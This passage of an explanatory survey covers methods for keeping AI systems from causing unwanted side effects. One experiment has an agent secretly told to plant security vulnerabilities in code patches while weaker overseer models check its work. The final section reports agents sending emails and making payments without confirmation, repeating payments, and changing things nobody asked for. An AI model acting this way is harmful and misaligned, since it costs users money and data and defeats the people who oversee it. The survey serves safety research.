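where η sets the size of the steps. If η is 0.3 and α is 0.05, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. The increases and decreases balance when one action in 20 is harmful, which is the target rate.

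Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average harm is at most

α + ((μ* − μ₀)/η + 1)/T

μ₀ is the starting weight, and μ* is a weight high enough to make the AI always choose the baseline action. If μ₀ is 0 and μ* is 3, the second term is 11/T, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent has chosen. It assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that somebody observes the harm correctly after each action, although limited errors and delays weaken the guarantee only gradually.

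It also assumes that every action other than the baseline gets a different score from at least one overseer. If all the overseers score a harmful action the same as the baseline, Δ is zero and no weight can deter the AI, which is the same problem as leaving a variable unprotected. If the action's scores differ only slightly from the baseline's, the weight has to be very high to deter the AI, which will then also avoid many useful actions.

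In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, with different amounts of effort, for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security vulnerability in the highest-effort patch. The lowest-effort patch was the baseline. Ten overseers, all running the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each patch and four random files from the project. The last column of the table is a comparison added here, not a result from Overman and Bayati. It gives the expected result of ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the highest-effort and lowest-effort patches, in the ratio that produces the same share of vulnerable patches.

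| Rule | Vulnerable patches | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the lowest effort | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the highest effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration works, since the share of vulnerable patches stays close to the target or below it. But the overseers' judgement seems to have added little. At the 5% target, the method solved only two or three more issues out of 300 than random choice would have, although random choice would need to know the share of vulnerable patches in advance. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged high-effort patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the share of vulnerable patches under a 5% target stayed at 6.1%, but it rose to 18.2% with a majority vote whose threshold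 also adapted.

The method did better in text-based adventure games, where the AI could win rewards by behaving unethically. In one game, a 10% target reduced ethical violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and preserved 76% of the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game and also counted the violations in separate queries, so the violation rates depend on its own judgement. Overman and Bayati also compared the method with a fixed-weight version of attainable utility preservation, in a gridworld where the risk of harming animals changed with the seasons. Both caused harm in about 23% of steps, but the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the fixed weight 62.

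The adjustable weight solves part of the tuning problem that worried Armstrong and Levinstein, but only where mistakes are tolerable. Every harmless action lowers the weight, so with the numbers above, 200 in a row would bring it from 3 to 0, and the AI would then ignore the overseers until it did some harm. Because ℓ can't exceed 1, a catastrophe would raise the weight no more than a single vulnerable patch would. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring individual actions.

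## Finding out what people want left alone

In Overman and Bayati's method, somebody has to observe harm before the penalty weight changes. People can also help earlier, by telling the AI what it may change or by giving it evidence that lets it work this out. If Armstrong is right that human values define which impacts are large, designers need this kind of evidence to choose which variables to protect.

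### Asking before acting

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of a robot's world into three groups. The robot knows that it may change the free features, such as its own position, and that it must never change the locked ones. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

A plan that changes only free features may be very slow, so the robot can ask whether it may change others. In one example, it has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and some also involve moving a box. To find which features to ask about, the robot first works out its best plan as if it were free to change every feature whose status is unknown. It then locks unknown features that this plan changes and plans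 again, repeating until no new features turn up. In the example, this gives the carpet, the door and two boxes. The robot never asks about a third box or another door, because its best plan wouldn't change them whatever the answers were.

The robot may ask only one question, about k features. It picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question:

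min over q of max over q′ and C of [V(q′, C) − V(q, C)]

Here q is the question, q′ is any other question about k features, and C is the set of features the user would let the robot change. V is the value of the best safe plan after the user answers.

In an example from slides by Zhang and colleagues, there are three carpets, and the robot can ask about two of them. The route over carpets A and B has a cost of 0, the route over A alone has a cost of 1, the route over C alone has a cost of 10, and the route that avoids all three has a cost of 20. The last row of the table is not from the slides, but it uses the same costs.

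| Question | Worst case | Cost after this question | Cost after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Only C is allowed | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | Only A and B are allowed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | Only A and B are allowed | 20 | 0 | 20 |

By asking about A and C, the robot risks losing only 1 point. It risks losing more by asking about A and B, which seems natural because the shortest route crosses both. If the user wants A kept clean, permission to cross B is useless, and the robot has to take the longest route even if the user wouldn't have minded it crossing C.

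Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials in which a robot crossed a grid of 36 squares with ten carpets in random places. They scored each question from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (useless). Their method always scored 0, as they had proved it would. A faster method that builds its question greedily often did as well when the question covered few carpets. It did clearly worse when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, which allows 210 different questions.

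The trials involved no people, so they tested the choice of question and not the quality of the answers. A user might allow the robot to move a box without knowing what is inside. The answer may also depend on other features. For example, a user may not mind an open kitchen door as long as the front door stays shut, so that the cat can't escape. Zhang and colleagues discuss such conditions, but including them greatly increases the number of plans the robot has to compare.

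A poorly chosen question does no harm, because the robot still treats everything else as locked, though it may have to take a slower route. If no safe plan exists, the robot has to keep asking. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, looks for a way to ask about as few features as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that there is none.

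### Lists of permitted changes

Alex Turner proposed a related method called whitelisting, in which the designers list the changes an AI may make and penalise all others. The AI estimates what kind of object each thing around it is. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is a pile of shards, and a collision reverses these percentages. Unless the list permits vases to become shards, the robot receives a penalty proportional to the 80 percentage points that moved from "vase" to "shards".

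The AI could learn a list of acceptable changes from videos that show them. Each entry includes the direction of the change, so the list can permit turning shards into a vase without permitting breaking a vase into shards.

Turner tested the method in 100 small gridworlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects on the way to its goal. An agent with a list of permitted changes reached the goal every time without breaking anything, as long as it could recognise objects fairly reliably. When its recognition was least reliable, it left up to about ten of the gridworlds unfinished.

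A list of what to protect and a list of what to permit fail differently when designers forget something. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of change, of which 50 are harmful. The designers think of 60% of each group and judge all of those correctly. If they list what to protect, the 20 harmful kinds they forgot go unpenalised. If they list what to permit, the AI is penalised for all 50 harmful kinds, but also for the 380 harmless kinds they forgot.

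Those 380 omissions matter more as tasks become more complicated. If a plan needs five harmless changes, and each has a 60% chance of being on the list, the chance that all five are on it is about 8%. Designers would be under pressure to add entries quickly, and each hasty addition could permit something harmful.

Krakovna objected that a change can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Turning a tree into logs is normal in a plantation but not in somebody's garden. If the list contains only kinds of object, it has to permit this change in both places or in neither. Designers could write separate entries for each setting, but 1,000 kinds of change in 50 settings would require 50,000 entries.

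A list of permitted changes also depends on how the AI represents the world. Turner pointed out that wiping a hard drive with a strong magnet would bring no penalty, because the drive is still a hard drive afterwards. An AI that comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles might no longer count removing the tiles as a change to the floor. Forbidding everything not on the list therefore protects only against changes that the AI can represent.

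Turner's version also gave the AI a reason to interfere, because it penalised the AI for unlisted changes no matter who caused them. An inaction baseline might remove that reason.

### Reading preferences from a room

People leave evidence of what they want even when nobody asks them. If a room has been in use for years and still contains an intact vase, the people who use it have probably been careful not to break it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for inferring preferences from the state of a room when a robot first arrives.

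The robot assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for some time. It represents her preferences as a set of weights, θ, on features such as the number of broken vases. It also assumes that she chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good for her, but nearly always picks an action that is much better than the rest. For any θ, the robot can then calculate how likely Alice was to leave the room in its present state, s₀:

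p(s₀ | θ) = sum over all histories h that end in s₀ of p(h | θ)

The method looks for the weights that make the present state most likely, while accounting for the robot's prior beliefs. The robot then adds these inferred preferences to its task goal, using a number to set the balance between the two.

A simplified example shows where the evidence comes from. Suppose Alice crosses the room by one of four equally short routes, and three of them would break the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 25% chance of surviving one crossing. Suppose the chance is 95% if she does care. An intact vase is then 3.8 times as likely after one crossing if she cares than if she doesn't. After ten independent crossings, an intact vase is more than 600,000 times as likely if she cares.

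Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small simulated rooms: one with no safeguard, one that penalised any change in the features, and relative reachability. For every method with a safeguard, they tuned the balance between the task and the safeguard. "Partly" in the table means the robot succeeded only with a small penalty weight.

| Test | No safeguard | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
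|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train running, as the task asks | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Keep the train running without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

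The new method succeeded in five of six tests, and relative reachability in three. The penalty on any change did badly with the moving train. The robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train's position stops changing.

In the tests with a battery-powered train, one of the two original batteries was missing and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that using up a battery was acceptable. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using the other battery, even though Alice wanted this side effect.

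The last test shows the main weakness of this kind of evidence. Alice's route never took her near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot learned almost nothing about the vase and walked through it. When the researchers no longer told the robot where Alice had started, it also considered starting points from which her shortest route would have broken the vase. The vase's survival then became evidence that she cared about it, and the robot avoided it.

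That method doesn't help with things that no person could have changed. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it, but they didn't put it there, so an AI using the method would not infer that they want it. This hardly matters for a household robot, but it could matter a great deal for an AI powerful enough to change the atmosphere.

The method also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been active. Two apples in a basket suggest an interest in apples if she has had a few minutes to pick them. If she has had all day, they suggest she doesn't care much about them. Overestimating the time is less of a problem when the robot is inferring what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that somebody protected it.

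Shah and colleagues chose the features by hand and gave the robot an accurate model of how the room works. If they had left out "broken vase", the robot could not have learned that people want vases left intact. A real room may also show what its occupants can afford more than what they want, so a robot that sees a leaking roof should not conclude that they like the leak.

### Learning from corrections

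People often don't realize they mind something until they see a machine do it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) starts with a robot that knows its task but nothing about its side effects. The robot collects feedback, learns to predict a penalty for each action in each situation, and then plans again.

The designers set a limit, called slack, on how much worse the robot may do its task, and the robot picks the plan within that limit that has the lowest learned penalty. This replaces subtracting the penalty from the task score, as in the formula U = u − μR. Suppose the robot can push a box across a rug in 20 seconds or around it in 24. With a slack of 4 seconds it goes around, but with a slack of 3 it goes across and dirties the rug.

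This avoids having to say how many seconds a clean rug is worth. But a limit of 3 seconds would rule out the longer route even if the rug were priceless. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method for side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous.

They compared several kinds of feedback in simulations of pushing a box and of driving past puddles, where driving too fast could splash pedestrians.

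| Feedback | What the AI learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | How bad each action is | People find it hard to give exact numbers |
| Approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions | Which actions are acceptable | Differences between mild and severe harm |
| Corrections while the AI works | A better action in each situation where somebody stops it | Other actions that would have been acceptable |
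| Demonstrations of the whole task | Where its own plan differs from a person's | Anything in situations that the person never enters |

Corrections needed the fewest examples, but somebody had to watch the robot all the time. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 examples. Demonstrations didn't always do so, even with many more examples.

The difference between mild and severe harm matters when the robot can't avoid harm altogether. Suppose one route causes three mild side effects with a penalty of 5 each, and another causes two severe ones with a penalty of 10 each. The first route is better because its total penalty is 15, compared with 20 for the second. A robot that has learned only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" will count three unacceptable side effects on the first route and two on the second, so it will choose the second.

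A more basic failure occurs if the robot's description of the world leaves out the feature people care about. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing floor type from the box-pushing robot's description. People's feedback then seemed contradictory, because they objected to pushing the box in some places but not others, and the robot could not tell that the difference was the rug. The robot was worse at avoiding side effects with every kind of feedback the researchers tried.

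In that case, it may be easier to change the room. The same paper proposes that a person look at the robot's planned routes and make small changes to its surroundings, such as moving the rug. The robot doesn't need to know what a rug is, but the person has to predict the robot's behaviour well enough to know what to move.

### What other people can still do

An AI can keep its own options open and still take away somebody else's. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't. A penalty on changes in the robot's own abilities would miss this, just as it would miss the slow gas leak.

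Klassen and colleagues instead start from a list of goals that other people, animals or machines might pursue after the AI has finished. Each entry pairs a goal G with an agent i and has a weight w. The AI looks for a plan that achieves its own goal with the lowest value of

Σ w(G, i) × [1 if agent i can no longer achieve G, otherwise 0]

The weights can express how likely or important each goal is. The AI could also protect the particular plans that others are likely to follow, so they don't have to find new ones.

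In the main example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. The truck can clean up to three of them. The shortest route to its factory cuts off a beaver from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon from a fountain. A more careful plan leaves the tree and the fountain accessible, although the raccoon has to go a different way.

The researchers compared four ways of planning on this problem and on 11 others adapted from standard tests. One ignored side effects, one changed as few facts about the world as possible, one protected the plans that others were likely to follow, and one protected the goals on the list. The table shows three of the problems and omits the method that protected plans.

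| Problem | No safeguard | Fewest changed facts | Protecting goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 17 facts changed, 3 goals blocked | 13 facts changed, 3 goals blocked | 1 goal blocked |
| A floor-tile problem | 6 facts changed, 0 goals blocked | 2 facts changed, 1 goal blocked | 0 goals blocked |
| A storage problem | 14 facts changed, 2 goals blocked | 10 facts changed, 0 goals blocked | 0 goals blocked |

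In the floor-tile problem, the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. In the storage problem, the ordinary plan blocked two goals, and the plan with fewer changes left both achievable. The number of changed facts was therefore an unreliable guide to what others could still do, even in very small worlds.

Protecting goals took more computation. Finding a plan for the truck took 38 seconds instead of half a second, because the program also had to find plans for the animals.

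The method replaces a list of variables with a list of other agents' goals, and that list can be incomplete too. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might block unlisted goals to protect the listed ones. The method also checks each goal separately. Suppose two drivers each need a parking space and the robot takes one of the last two. Either driver could still park, so neither goal counts as blocked, but they can't both park.

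### Language-model agents

The robots in these experiments start with almost no information about what people mind. A language model can predict from its training text that people usually don't want strangers to see their emails or an assistant to spend their money without permission. It could sort many of Zhang and colleagues' unknown features into free and locked ones, and leave only the doubtful cases for the user.

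Even a small error rate could matter if a planning system searches for the highest-scoring plan that a language model permits. Suppose the language model examines 50 harmful changes and has a 2% chance of wrongly permitting each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it permits at least one is about 64%. The planning system will use that change if it helps with the task.

A model may also know what people mind and still not act on it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, as an office assistant. They sorted its tools into those that only calculated or read something, those that made changes the model could correct later, and those that did things nobody could undo. Sending an email belonged to the last group because the recipient may already have read it.

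The model had instructions to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. In 498 tasks, it still took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. It also changed things unrelated to the request in 10% of the tasks.

Training on correct examples almost eliminated the problem for the same kinds of office task, and the success rate rose from 53% to 99%. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the models in an online shop whose tools had not appeared in the training. The original model took 7 irreversible actions without confirmation in 547 tasks, while two versions trained on office tasks took 24 and 37. On tasks that involved a purchase, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. They sometimes paid again if the simulated user objected to the wording of the answer.

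The trained models had apparently learned to ask before using certain tools, rather than before any irreversible action. Kovalenko and Redchych tried to correct this by adding each tool's effect to its description and varying the tools' names during training, but this only reduced the number of unconfirmed actions in the shop from 24 to 19. Another form of training, which contrasted good actions with bad ones, reduced it to 5, but the model then completed 67% of the shop tasks instead of 84%.

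These results concern what the models did, so they don't settle what the models knew. The original model may not have known that sending an email is irreversible, or it may have known and sent it anyway. Researchers could test this by asking a model which actions can be undone and then watching what it does with the same tools. If it answers correctly but still takes irreversible actions without asking, telling it more about side effects is unlikely to help much.

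The 15.2% rate of unauthorised changes in the office tests described earlier suggests that larger models also make changes nobody asked for. Kovalenko and Redchych cite two other measurements from 2026. *ClawsBench*, which uses simulated email, calendar and document services, found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs. A study by Li looked at cases where an agent couldn't yet tell whether its first attempt at a change had worked, or where the system had delivered a request twice. Frontier agents repeated the change in 56% to 74% of these cases, which could mean paying a bill twice.

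Some of these mistakes can be prevented without changing the model. In one comparison in Li's study, giving each request a key that lets the receiving system recognise duplicates reduced repeated changes from 28% to 4%. Software outside the model could also block every irreversible action until the user confirms it.

Such software needs to identify which actions are irreversible. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 tools that found these labels to be widespread but too coarse to indicate what a particular call will do. For example, a tool for editing files has the same label whether it is used to correct a spelling mistake or erase the only copy of a contract.
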